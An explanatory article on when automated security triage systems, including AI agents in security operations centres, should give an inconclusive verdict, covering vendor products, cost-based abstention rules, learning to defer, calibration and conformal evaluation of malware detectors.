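# Inconclusive verdicts in automated security decisions: when an AI system should abstain, and what abstention does to trust

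## What is an inconclusive verdict, and where do security systems give one?

An inconclusive verdict is a security system's finding that the evidence does not justify calling a case malicious or benign. The case may be a file, an email, a bug report or an alert, which is a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. In a first step called triage, someone there closes each alert or passes it on for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of SOC staff. The first does triage, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for threats that raised no alert. Software vendors now sell AI agents that do first-tier work, but only some of them can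 decline to answer.

Suppose someone signs in to the account of a payroll clerk in Leeds at 02:40. The password is right, but the network address is in Lisbon and the company has no record of the laptop. This triggers a detection rule for unusual sign-ins. The triage system then collects the available evidence: the clerk's earlier sign-ins, the reputation of the address, the record of the second login step on her phone, and any later activity in the session.

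Suppose a security system raises an alert about a clerk's login. If twenty other accounts at the company had failed logins from the same address within the hour, and the session created a mail rule that forwards invoices to an outside mailbox, the system can call the alert malicious. If the clerk approved the login on her phone and her calendar shows she is at a conference in Lisbon, the alert is benign. But if the address belongs to a commercial VPN with thousands of users, the phone record has not arrived, and the session opened three emails and ended, the evidence fits both a thief and a travelling clerk, so the right verdict is "inconclusive".

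Either firm answer can be wrong. Calling an intruder benign is a missed attack (a false negative), and calling the clerk an intruder is a false alarm (a false positive). A missed attack usually does far more harm. A system abstains when it gives no verdict, and it defers when it also hands the case to a named alternative, normally a human reviewer. Escalation is the broader term for passing a case to an analyst for any reason, including a confident finding of malice, so an analyst's queue holds cases with a firm verdict as well as cases without one. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives a verdict.

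### Four reasons for giving no verdict

Sometimes part of the evidence suggests an attack and part suggests legitimate activity. A Google Cloud post on labelling alerts describes an alert for an injected string that was a real sign of attack, but the sender was AcmeSec Labs, an outside red team (a firm that attacks a client's systems by agreement, to test them) working for the organisation. More logs would not help, since the analyst already has the facts. Neither "true positive" nor "false positive" fits well, so many SOCs add a category for activity that matches an attack but is legitimate.

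In other cases the evidence is missing. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks. These analysts saw only the logs that the customer chose to share. At one SOC that did security-cleared work, some customers' network diagrams were classified, so an analyst might never see the diagram needed to judge an alarm. Evidence can also be late. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, Google's agent by default waits five minutes after an alert before it starts, so that events still in transit can arrive. Customers can extend the delay to twenty minutes.

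A case may also be unlike any the system has processed before. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues recalled a flood of ICMP traffic (the messages that network devices use to test connections and report errors) in volumes his SOC did not normally see. The networking team could not explain it. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling anyone. Such novelty is weak evidence of an attack, because legitimate networks change constantly, but it leaves the system without similar past cases for comparison. An entire class of alerts can also be new to a model. The research model in CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* covers detections on Windows computers, so the Lisbon login would fall outside what it covers.

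The last reason is a lack of authority. An analyst at a monitoring firm told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications". Software works under similar limits. Many SOCs use Splunk's Enterprise Security to collect and search their alerts. Splunk lets administrators mark each response action as automatic or as needing approval, and its agent asks for double confirmation before it disables a user. A system might be quite sure that a thief controls the clerk's account and still lack permission to lock it on payday. In such a case the evidence is conclusive and only the action is undecided. A product can record both facts if it has separate fields for verdict and action, but with a single field it risks labelling a confident finding as doubtful. Sometimes authority also affects the verdict itself. An engineer in the same interviews explained that a customer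 who already knows about the activity behind an alarm will call it a false positive, and the monitoring firm cannot settle that alone.

### Suspicious, unsure, or waiting for data

A "suspicious" verdict differs from an inconclusive one because it leans towards malice. In Triage Warden's *Verdict Types*, the documentation of a small triage project, "suspicious" means a likely threat and sends the case to an analyst, whereas "inconclusive" means insufficient data and leads to a request for more. Malware tools make a similar distinction. ReversingLabs' *Spectra Detect Report Schema*, for example, has separate values for "unknown" and "suspicious" files, alongside "goodware" and "malicious".

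Not every vendor separates inconclusive cases from probable attacks. The agent in Datadog's *Bits AI Security Analyst* returns either "benign" or "suspicious", and Datadog defines "suspicious" as requiring further investigation. A probable break-in and a login with half its logs missing therefore get the same label, and the analyst who opens the case has to work out which it is.

Giving no result is worse than giving a label with several meanings, because a missing result can be mistaken for a clean one. A contributor to a mailing list of OASIS, the standards body behind the STIX format for exchanging threat information, objected to a draft in which a missing result implied that a scan had finished and found nothing malicious. He proposed making the field compulsory, with "suspicious", "unknown" and "error" as separate values beside "malicious" and "benign". The same problem arises with AI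 agents, which can crash, time out or meet a data format that they do not support. In Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a setting determines whether the automated workflow stops or skips to the next step if the agent fails, but neither outcome is a judgement about the evidence.

A low confidence score is different again, because it comes with a verdict. Downstream software that reads only the label will treat "false positive, 55%" as a false positive. The score leads to abstention when somebody sets a threshold below which the verdict has no effect. Google's example workflow closes high-confidence false positives immediately and sends those with low or medium confidence to an analyst. For true positives, it takes steps such as isolating a computer regardless of confidence, though customers can add a confidence condition. Any threshold also depends on calibration, which is how closely stated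 confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. Of the verdicts given at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct.

A request for more data is a step toward a verdict. Google's agent spends at most twenty minutes reviewing its findings, looking for gaps, and planning and running further searches. If the question is still open when the searches end, the verdict should be inconclusive.

### What the products offer

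An earlier Splunk help page lists four possible recommendations from the agent: true positive, false positive, benign positive and "other". A benign positive is activity that looked suspicious but was expected, such as the hired red team's. Splunk's page defining the labels that analysts themselves apply describes "other" as a catchall for unclassified findings. The agent's "other" probably meant the same, so it gave the analyst no information about the state of the evidence. Analysts can also choose "undetermined", which is the default before anyone has chosen a label and, confusingly, also marks a finding that has no valid label because of an error. The current agent replaces "other" with "needs review". This is the closest to an inconclusive verdict among the large products compared here, although it gives the next step and leaves the reason to the accompanying explanation.

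Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent classifies each alert as a true positive or a false positive. It resolves the alerts it labels false positives and leaves the others open for an analyst. Its identity alerts, still in preview, include password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so the agent could receive an alert much like the clerk's and would have to give it one of the two labels. Analysts teaching the agent about an email also have only two choices, phishing or not malicious, and Microsoft's guide gives a comment that some emails "might be phishing" as an example of feedback likely to fail.

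| Product | Possible outputs | Where an unclear case goes |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk, AI SOC analyst | True positive, false positive, benign positive, needs review | To an analyst, under "needs review" |
| Microsoft, Security Alert Triage Agent | True positive, false positive | Into one of the two; the agent resolves false positives itself |
| Google Cloud, Triage and Investigation Agent | True or false positive, with a confidence level | Wherever the customer's workflow sends that confidence level |
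| CrowdStrike, detection triage | True or false positive, with a calibrated confidence score | Outside the high-confidence tier that governs automatic closing |
| Datadog, Bits AI Security Analyst | Benign, suspicious | Most naturally into "suspicious" |

CrowdStrike's published results give an idea of how often a system can abstain without labelling a case inconclusive. On a test set of real Windows detections, its reasoning model was right 82.6% of the time. CrowdStrike then set a high-confidence threshold at which 98% of "false positive" verdicts and 99% of "true positive" verdicts were correct. Above that threshold, the model identified 64.8% of the false positives and 53.0% of the true positives, compared with 21.8% and 34.7% for a version that gave its label without reasoning first. Roughly a third of the false alarms and nearly half of the real threats therefore stayed below the threshold.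 The product has no "inconclusive" verdict, but in practice it abstains on those cases. These are the vendor's own figures, and with this test set's mix of cases, 2% of the "false positive" verdicts above the threshold still concerned real threats.

### Why the choice matters in a SOC

Most alerts are benign, and for a long time the evidence for this came mainly from asking analysts. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 more in seven SOCs. Their title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of alerts were false positives and added, "but we still have to look at them". The figures survey respondents gave varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

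The interviews also changed what the 99% seems to mean. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues reported that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem, which seemed to conflict with the complaints. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of the unwanted alarms were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity was legitimate. For example, rules that detect outdated versions of Java fire constantly at companies that knowingly run outdated Java. Other alarms came from crude rules. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. To judge such alerts, a system needs knowledge of the business that technical evidence about the event does not provide.

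Later measurements put the base rate, the share of all cases that are malicious, far lower than the interviews suggested. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC logged over four years. Ndichu and colleagues, citing that work, give the share of daily alerts linked to true attacks as about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Other SOCs will have different rates, but at anything like this one, a system could call every alert benign and be right almost always while missing every attack.

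Closing an alert is a more serious decision than it looks. A human reviews the alerts that an agent marks as malicious, but an alert the agent resolves as a false positive leaves the open queue, and nobody may look at it again unless the SOC samples its closed cases. An inconclusive verdict keeps the case open, but someone has to spend time on it.

That time is scarce. The Ponemon Institute's 2026 survey, as reported in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, seven staff to manage them, and 37% of alerts investigated. If those seven people investigated that 37% by hand in eight-hour shifts, each would handle about 229 alerts a day at roughly two minutes apiece, so many of the investigations must be automated or very brief. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned the survey. *State of AI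 in the SOC 2026*, from Prophet Security, also a vendor, reports a median of only about 100 alerts a day. Differences in organisation size and in what counts as an alert may explain some of the forty-fold gap, and neither number deserves much weight alone. But even 100 alerts a day would strain many teams. Prophet's median time for a thorough investigation is about 45 minutes, so 100 alerts would need 75 hours of work a day, or more than nine full shifts. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock.

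Review capacity is the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Alert fatigue sets in when alerts exceed that capacity for long. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which no analyst makes any decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming for high severity scores, and an attacker who knows this can stay below the scores that analysts look for.

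Passing a case upwards does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2013 a detection tool at the American retailer Target detected malware attackers were using to steal customers' card data. The company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust of the tool may have played a part. They also found that analysts at monitoring firms who feared blame raised more alarms with customers than they needed to, "to be on the safe side". An AI system that abstains freely would give staff even more cases to review.

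Deferral also requires a person to take the deferred case. In a survey with 444 responses, SANS (2026), a training and research institute, found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Where no workflow assigns inconclusive cases to anyone, those alerts can sit unread beside alerts that no system examined.

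## When is abstaining better than deciding?

An inconclusive verdict takes a reviewer's time, and a wrong verdict can cause damage. The usual way to weigh the two is Chow's rule, from 1970, under which a system abstains when the expected loss from the best available verdict exceeds the loss from abstaining. The rule grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading a character as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the cost-based model of abstention.

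In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct verdict, and c for abstaining. If a file has a 70% chance of being malicious, calling it malicious has a 30% chance of error, so the expected penalty is 0.3. The system should abstain if c is 0.2 and give the verdict if c is 0.4. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the two-class rule as three zones: malicious when the probability that the file is malicious is above 1 − c, benign when it is below c, and no verdict in between. Once c reaches 0.5, there is no reason to abstain, because the more likely of two verdicts has at most a 50% chance of being wrong. The system only needs to know which zone the probability falls in. With c at 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a verdict of malicious.

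### Unequal costs

In security, missed attacks and false alarms differ enormously in cost. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) therefore argued that a detector should choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost, even if another verdict is more likely to be right. It names only two earlier intrusion-detection papers that took costs into account.

Let p be the probability that a case is malicious, C_miss the cost of a missed attack, C_alarm the cost of acting on a false alarm, and c the cost of a human review. Correct outcomes cost nothing, and for now the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

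- closing the case: p × C_miss
- acting on it, for example by locking the account: (1 − p) × C_alarm
- sending it to a reviewer: c

Review has a lower expected cost than closing when p is above c / C_miss, and a lower expected cost than acting when p is below 1 − c / C_alarm. The system should abstain when p is between those two values. This range exists only if c is below C_miss × C_alarm / (C_miss + C_alarm), which is the expected cost of a verdict in the hardest case, where closing and acting have equal expected costs. If a review costs more than that, guessing costs less even in the hardest case.

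Suppose that, for the payroll clerk's login from Lisbon, missing a thief costs 1,000, locking out the real clerk costs 10, and a review costs 1. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. With these costs, the system should abstain whenever p, the probability that the login is a thief's, is between 0.001 and 0.9. If the other two costs stayed the same, review would remain worthwhile for the hardest cases until it cost about 9.9.

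The band is lopsided. The system may act when it is 90% sure of malice, but it must be 99.9% sure that a case is benign before closing it, so a single confidence threshold for both verdicts makes no sense at these costs. Even CrowdStrike's high-confidence tier would be too loose, because the 2% chance of malice left in its "false positive" verdicts makes closing cost 20, against 1 for a review. (On live alerts, with fewer real attacks than in the test set, the share of wrong closures should be smaller.)

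If one alert in 10,000 is a true attack, closing an average alert has an expected cost of 0.1, a tenth of the cost of a review. A system that knows only that an alert fired should therefore close it. Abstaining is worthwhile only when the evidence makes an attack at least about ten times as likely as usual. On these figures, sending every poorly documented alert to a person costs a SOC more than it saves.

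### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss attacks and raise false alarms. Let m be the share of malicious cases the reviewer wrongly clears and f the share of benign cases they wrongly flag. The expected cost of review is then c + p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_alarm.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), analysts working without AI help missed 17% of one set of malicious emails and wrongly flagged 35% of benign ones. Taking these rates as plausible values (m = 0.17 and f = 0.35) shrinks the band from 0.001–0.9 to about 0.005–0.03.

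| Probability of malice | Close | Act | Review, perfect reviewer | Review, fallible reviewer | Cheapest with the fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1 | 4.5 | Close |
| 0.002 | 2 | 10.0 | 1 | 4.8 | Close |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 1 | 6.2 | Review |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9.0 | 1 | 21.2 | Act |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5.0 | 1 | 87.8 | Act |
| 0.95 | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | 162.7 | Act |

Reviewer errors narrow the abstention band at both ends, but for different reasons. At the bottom, almost every case is benign, and the reviewer wrongly flags 35% of benign cases. These false alarms raise the expected loss from each review by 3.5, from 1 to about 4.5, so the system should require stronger evidence of an attack before requesting one. At the top, the problem is missed attacks. Sending a real thief's case to this reviewer carries a 17% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 170, whereas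 locking out an innocent clerk loses 10. A lockout therefore has the lower expected loss once malice is even modestly likely.

The highest price worth paying for a review also falls, from 9.9 to about 4.8. In general, the fallible reviewer's limit is the perfect reviewer's limit multiplied by 1 − m − f. If m and f sum to 1, the reviewer does no better than random flagging, and no review is worth paying for.

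This result is not enough to justify a SOC locking every account with a 4% chance of compromise. At the upper end of the band, that policy locks out about 32 innocent people for each thief, and the thirtieth lockout in a week may well do more harm than the first. The result also depends on the action having a low cost. If acting meant taking a production server offline at a cost of 200, the same reviewer would be worth consulting when the probability of compromise was between about 0.08 and 0.43. A reviewer's m and f are also not fixed. The trial awarded four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a benign email, and analysts who believed that a miss was a hundred times as bad as a false alarm would probably flag more emails of both kinds.

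### Unknown costs and inexact probabilities

The calculation needs figures that few organisations have. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has, and that practitioners usually don't know the costs. It proposes limiting how often the classifier may abstain instead. This avoids having to estimate the cost of a breach, though whoever sets the limit must still judge how much review is worth. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this on remote-sensing images.

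A threshold of 0.001 is particularly hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 closed alerts is an attack, a SOC would have to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks.

Work outside security gives some idea of how well cost-based abstention works. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) used 47,837 support tickets that each had to go to one of eight queues. It assumed a cost of 0 for a correct route, 1 for human triage and 5 for a wrong route, so a system should route a ticket only when it is at least 80% sure. A simple classifier trained on past tickets did best with a threshold of 0.60 on its own score, which suggests that it was right more often than the score implied. Abstaining below that threshold reduced wrong routes from 15.3% to 3.5% and the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472, which implies that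 about 30% of tickets went to a person. Selective abstention beat both routing everything and deferring everything in 14 of the 16 cost settings tested.

Language models that had seen at most 24 example tickets did much worse, and the best was right only 47.7% of the time. After Gupta corrected their confidence scores against known answers, seven of the eight model set-ups deferred every ticket at the 80% threshold, and the eighth routed 19 out of 1,000. Chow's rule worked as intended here, since a penalty of 1 for deferring every ticket is better than a penalty of 5 for being wrong about half the time. But an organisation that deployed those models would have automated almost nothing. The comparison also favours the simple classifier, which had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models had no descriptions of the queues.

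An AI agent has a threshold for acting rather than escalating, even if nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models decisions from recorded human data, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction rule was, made its own prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was its implicit threshold, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. If the human reviewer is always right, the best threshold is 1 minus the loss from an escalation divided by the loss from an error. GPT-5-mini therefore behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. Model size did not predict the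 threshold.

Telling the model how much worse an error was than an escalation helped only slightly on its own. When the prompt said an error was four times as bad, Qwen3.5-9B chose the better option by that measure 63.9% of the time, against 62.0% without that sentence. It reached 78.8% when it could also reason at length before choosing. None of these tasks involved an attacker, but a SOC that buys a triage agent has the same reason to measure the agent's escalation threshold before relying on it.

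The available test on security data is a simulation. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) ran two standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, and compared rules for escalating an alert. They counted a missed attack as equal to ten false alarms, so the break-even probability for escalating is 1/11, or about 0.09. Their proposed rule escalates every alert whose calibrated probability of being an attack is at or above that level, and also any alert marked as highly uncertain. Compared with an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the rule reduced one classifier's missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. The weighted total of errors fell from 249,889 to 43,256. The other classifier's missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77.

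No analysts took part in the simulation. A fixed threshold of 0.7 represented people who trust raw confidence scores too much, and Chowdhury and Tanvir leave a study with 40 participants to future work. The uncertainty override had no effect on the results, because it covers probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55 and the rule already escalates everything from 0.09 upwards. The gain therefore comes from calibration and a lower threshold, and it is measured with the same costs that were used to set that threshold. The simulation doesn't test abstention either, because its only outputs are "escalate" and "close". Its mix of cases is also far from a SOC's. The classifier with the most misses overlooked 32,490 attacks, and a SOC with one true attack per 10,000 alerts would see that many only after about 325 million alerts.

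### The cost and value of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that review takes no time. In practice, an intruder can keep working while the case waits in a queue, so the expected harm from waiting grows with the probability of an attack. Suppose the wait allows a real intruder to do 50 units of damage, a twentieth of the damage from a missed attack. Even with a perfect reviewer, the top of the band drops from 0.9 to 0.15, while the bottom hardly moves. A temporary restriction, such as blocking the clerk's session from the payroll system until someone has looked, reduces that harm and makes review worthwhile for more cases.

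Waiting can also be worthwhile because it brings in evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the clerk's login is a thief's, and the missing phone record will arrive in five minutes. Clerks approve their own logins on the phone 95% of the time, and thieves trick them into approving a login 10% of the time. If the record shows an approval, the chance of a thief falls to about 0.1% and the system should close the case. If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 15% and the system should lock the account. The expected loss from waiting and then deciding is about 1.5, compared with 6.2 for sending the case to the fallible reviewer now. Waiting is better unless a thief could do about half the total damage in those five minutes.

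*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice between abstaining and deciding as an optimal stopping problem, a mathematical problem about when to stop gathering evidence and act. In Shaikh's model, a small language model can hand a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. At the last step, it should do so if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ is the penalty for a handover and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the handover penalty is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 80%. Before the last step, the small model also has to allow for the chance that its next piece of evidence will settle the matter at a smaller penalty than a handover. Shaikh proves that the best policy still uses a threshold, but the threshold changes over time. The proof assumes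 that successive pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed, but log entries from a single intrusion seldom are.

### Learning to defer

The error rates m and f in the example are averages over ordinary emails, but a system that abstains well sends its reviewer the cases it found hard, and many of those are hard for people too. If the phone record never arrives, the analyst can't read it either. If the reviewer misses 40% of the attacks among deferred cases instead of 17%, the band in the worked example narrows to about 0.007–0.014, and review has almost no use. Other cases may be hard only for the system, such as when an analyst knows about the conference in Lisbon and the software has no record of it. The value of abstaining therefore depends on how accurate the reviewer is on the deferred cases.

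In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) train a model to account for the reviewer's accuracy when deciding whether to abstain, a method they call learning to defer. Ordinary training with an abstention option applies a fixed penalty each time the model abstains. Madras and colleagues replace it with the reviewer's expected error on that case, plus an extra penalty if review is expensive. They prove that the fixed penalty is a special case, correct when the reviewer's expected error is the same on every case. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should give its verdict on those cases, however unsure it is, and defer more readily on the illnesses the doctor knows well.

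Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when all errors are equally harmful and review adds no burden, a model should defer if the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. Under this rule, the model decides a login it is 70% sure about if analysts get such logins right 60% of the time, but defers on one it is 95% sure about if analysts get that kind right 99% of the time. A threshold based only on the model's confidence, set between 70% and 95%, would send the first login to an analyst and leave the second to the model.

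Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, with "defer" as an extra output beside the ordinary labels. They show that training the classifier first can fail, for example when an expert handles one of two groups of cases perfectly and the model is too simple to learn both. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each, but joint training lets it leave the expert's group to the expert and learn the other properly.

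The same principle applies when there are several possible reviewers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a consultation fee for each expert to the expected loss from that expert's errors, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest total. A SOC could set such fees for a first-tier analyst, a senior investigator and a call to the customer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also limits how many cases each person can take. Its setting is close to a SOC's, with one model flagging possible fraud and a second deciding who should review each flag. In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) apply the method to security alerts and use analysts' feedback to adapt it. They reason that software handles large volumes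 of known patterns well but does badly in new situations that require context.

Learning to defer requires cases with both the analyst's decision and the true answer, which are hard to get in a SOC because the analyst's decision is the only answer on record for most alerts. Analysts are never wrong in such records, so a model trained on them would defer too much. Asking analysts to label fewer, better-chosen alerts saves effort (Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2022 simulation by Kim and Dán in which it made labelling three times as efficient), but it doesn't reveal when the analysts are mistaken. To find their mistakes, somebody has to check their work independently, as expert graders did for the 93 emails in Microsoft's trial. If one alert in 10,000 is a true attack, a random sample would need about a million alerts to include 100 attacks, so a SOC that wants to estimate m will probably have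 to plant attacks of its own.

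## How does a trained detector recognise that it cannot tell?

A system that follows the cost rules above has to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. A trained detector has learned from past cases labelled malicious or benign, and it gives each new case a score as well as a label. The simplest way to make it abstain is the confidence threshold described earlier.

Suppose a detector gives verdicts on 1,000 files. It is at least 95% confident about 500 of them and gets 10 of those wrong. It is between 85% and 95% confident about 250 and gets 25 wrong, between 70% and 85% confident about 150 and gets 30 wrong, and less than 70% confident about 100 and gets 40 wrong. The table shows the effect of raising the confidence threshold for a verdict, based on these invented figures. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that receive a verdict.

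| Confidence needed for a verdict | Verdicts given | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 100% | 105 | 10.5% |
| 70% | 900 | 90% | 65 | 7.2% |
| 85% | 750 | 75% | 35 | 4.7% |
| 95% | 500 | 50% | 10 | 2.0% |

As the threshold rises, reviewers must examine more files for each error removed. Raising it to 70% sends 100 files to reviewers and removes 40 errors, or 2.5 files per error. Raising it from 85% to 95% sends another 250 files and removes 25 errors, or ten files per error. Selective risk weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, so a SOC that considers one much more harmful than the other would draw up a separate table for each verdict.

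### Recalibration and its limits

Thresholds derived from costs work properly only if the detector's scores are real probabilities, and raw scores seldom are. Recalibration converts raw scores into probabilities using labelled cases that the detector did not train on. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve with two parameters, which takes little data but assumes that the curve has the right shape. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never falls. It can fit more shapes than Platt scaling, but with few labelled cases it also fits the noise.

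Both methods largely preserve the order of the scores, so they can't fix a detector that is most confident when it is wrong. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that good calibration doesn't imply a useful order either. A detector that is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

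Calibration is also based only on past files. Suppose 2,000 past files had scores that recalibration converts to a 5% chance of malice, and 100 of them were malicious. Then 100 files from a new malware family arrive with the same scores. The true share is now 200 in 2,100, or 9.5%, but the detector still reports 5% until somebody labels the new files and repeats the recalibration.

In *Prescience*, Deo, Dash and colleagues (2016) tried to detect this kind of ageing with Venn-Abers predictors, which fit isotonic regression twice for each new file, once as if the file were benign and once as if it were malicious. The resulting probabilities are close together when past data are enough to judge the file and far apart when they aren't. In a test on about 90,000 samples in date order, the method could identify when models were becoming obsolete.

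Researchers call such change concept drift. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes changes in how common certain features are, in the share of files that are malicious, and in what the same features imply. Strictly, only the last is concept drift, but security researchers use the term for all three because they can rarely tell them apart. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes most drift to malware authors, who add functions, disguise their code and adapt it to new environments. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), sudden drift is the easiest to detect, while gradual or recurring drift takes more elaborate methods.

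### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

A confidence threshold is much better at catching ambiguous cases, which lie between the known classes, than novel cases, which lie far from all of them.

A toy detector for Android apps might look only at how many permissions an app requests. The benign apps in its training data requested at most 4, and the malicious ones requested 6 to 10. For an app that requests n permissions, the detector estimates the probability of malice as 1 / (1 + e^(5 − n)). This gives 50% for an app with 5 permissions and 73% for one with 6, so a detector that required 80% confidence for a verdict would abstain on both.

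Now suppose an employer's device-management app arrives with 40 permissions. Nothing in the training data resembles it, but the formula gives a probability of malice above 99.99%. The formula measures only how far the app lies on the malicious side of the boundary at 5. Real detectors use thousands of features, but any confidence score that keeps growing with distance from the boundary has the same weakness. Neural networks also often give wrong verdicts with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

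Some new malware is neither ambiguous nor novel in the features the detector records. Barbero and colleagues describe a new family whose features are indistinguishable from those of benign apps. They also point out that asking for the phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. If the detector's features don't include an app's purpose, no scoring method will reveal the difference.

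One way to look for uncertainty beyond a single score is to train several models and see where they disagree. Another is to run one neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges that such methods can be well calibrated but objects that they require massive computation on raw program files.

### Conformal evaluation step by step

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) compares each new sample with the samples used to train the detector. Its method, conformal evaluation, tests whether the sample looks like a normal member of the class the detector chose, without changing the detector's verdict. Barbero and colleagues later provided a theoretical account of the method and versions that need less computation, under the name Transcendent.

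Suppose the toy detector calls a new app malicious. The evaluator gives the app a nonconformity score, α, which measures how unlike known malicious apps it is. The distance from the average malicious app will do. The evaluator then compares α with the scores of labelled malicious apps, the calibration examples. The p-value is the share of those examples that are at least as unusual as the new app:

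p = (number of calibration examples with a score of α or more) / (number of calibration examples)

If p is below the threshold for malicious verdicts, the evaluator rejects the verdict and the system abstains. Benign verdicts have their own calibration examples and threshold.

Suppose the calibration examples are 20 malicious apps: two with 6 permissions, four with 7, eight with 8, four with 9 and two with 10. Their average is 8. The table compares two nonconformity scores, distance from the average and closeness to the boundary at 5, with a rejection threshold of 0.15 for both.

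| Permissions | Detector's confidence in "malicious" | p-value by distance from the average | p-value by closeness to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98% | 0.60, accept | 0.90, accept |
| 6 | 73% | 0.20, accept | 0.10, reject |
| 40 | Above 99.99% | 0.00, reject | 1.00, accept |

A score based on distance from the average flags the novel app but misses the ambiguous one, while a score based on closeness to the boundary does the opposite. Whether conformal evaluation detects novelty therefore depends on the score. Barbero and colleagues list several, but their example for a linear detector uses closeness to the boundary, which would accept the app with 40 permissions. A SOC worried about both problems could compute a p-value from each score and abstain when either is too low.

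A p-value measures resemblance, not the chance that the verdict is right. The 0.60 in the table means that 60% of known malicious apps are at least as unusual as this one.

The evaluator sets the thresholds using calibration examples, which are cases with known answers. The evaluator computes p-values for these examples, tries many pairs of thresholds, and keeps the pair that best separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Barbero and colleagues considered only pairs that rejected fewer than 15% of cases, and chose the one with the highest F1 on the accepted verdicts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of malware that the detector finds).

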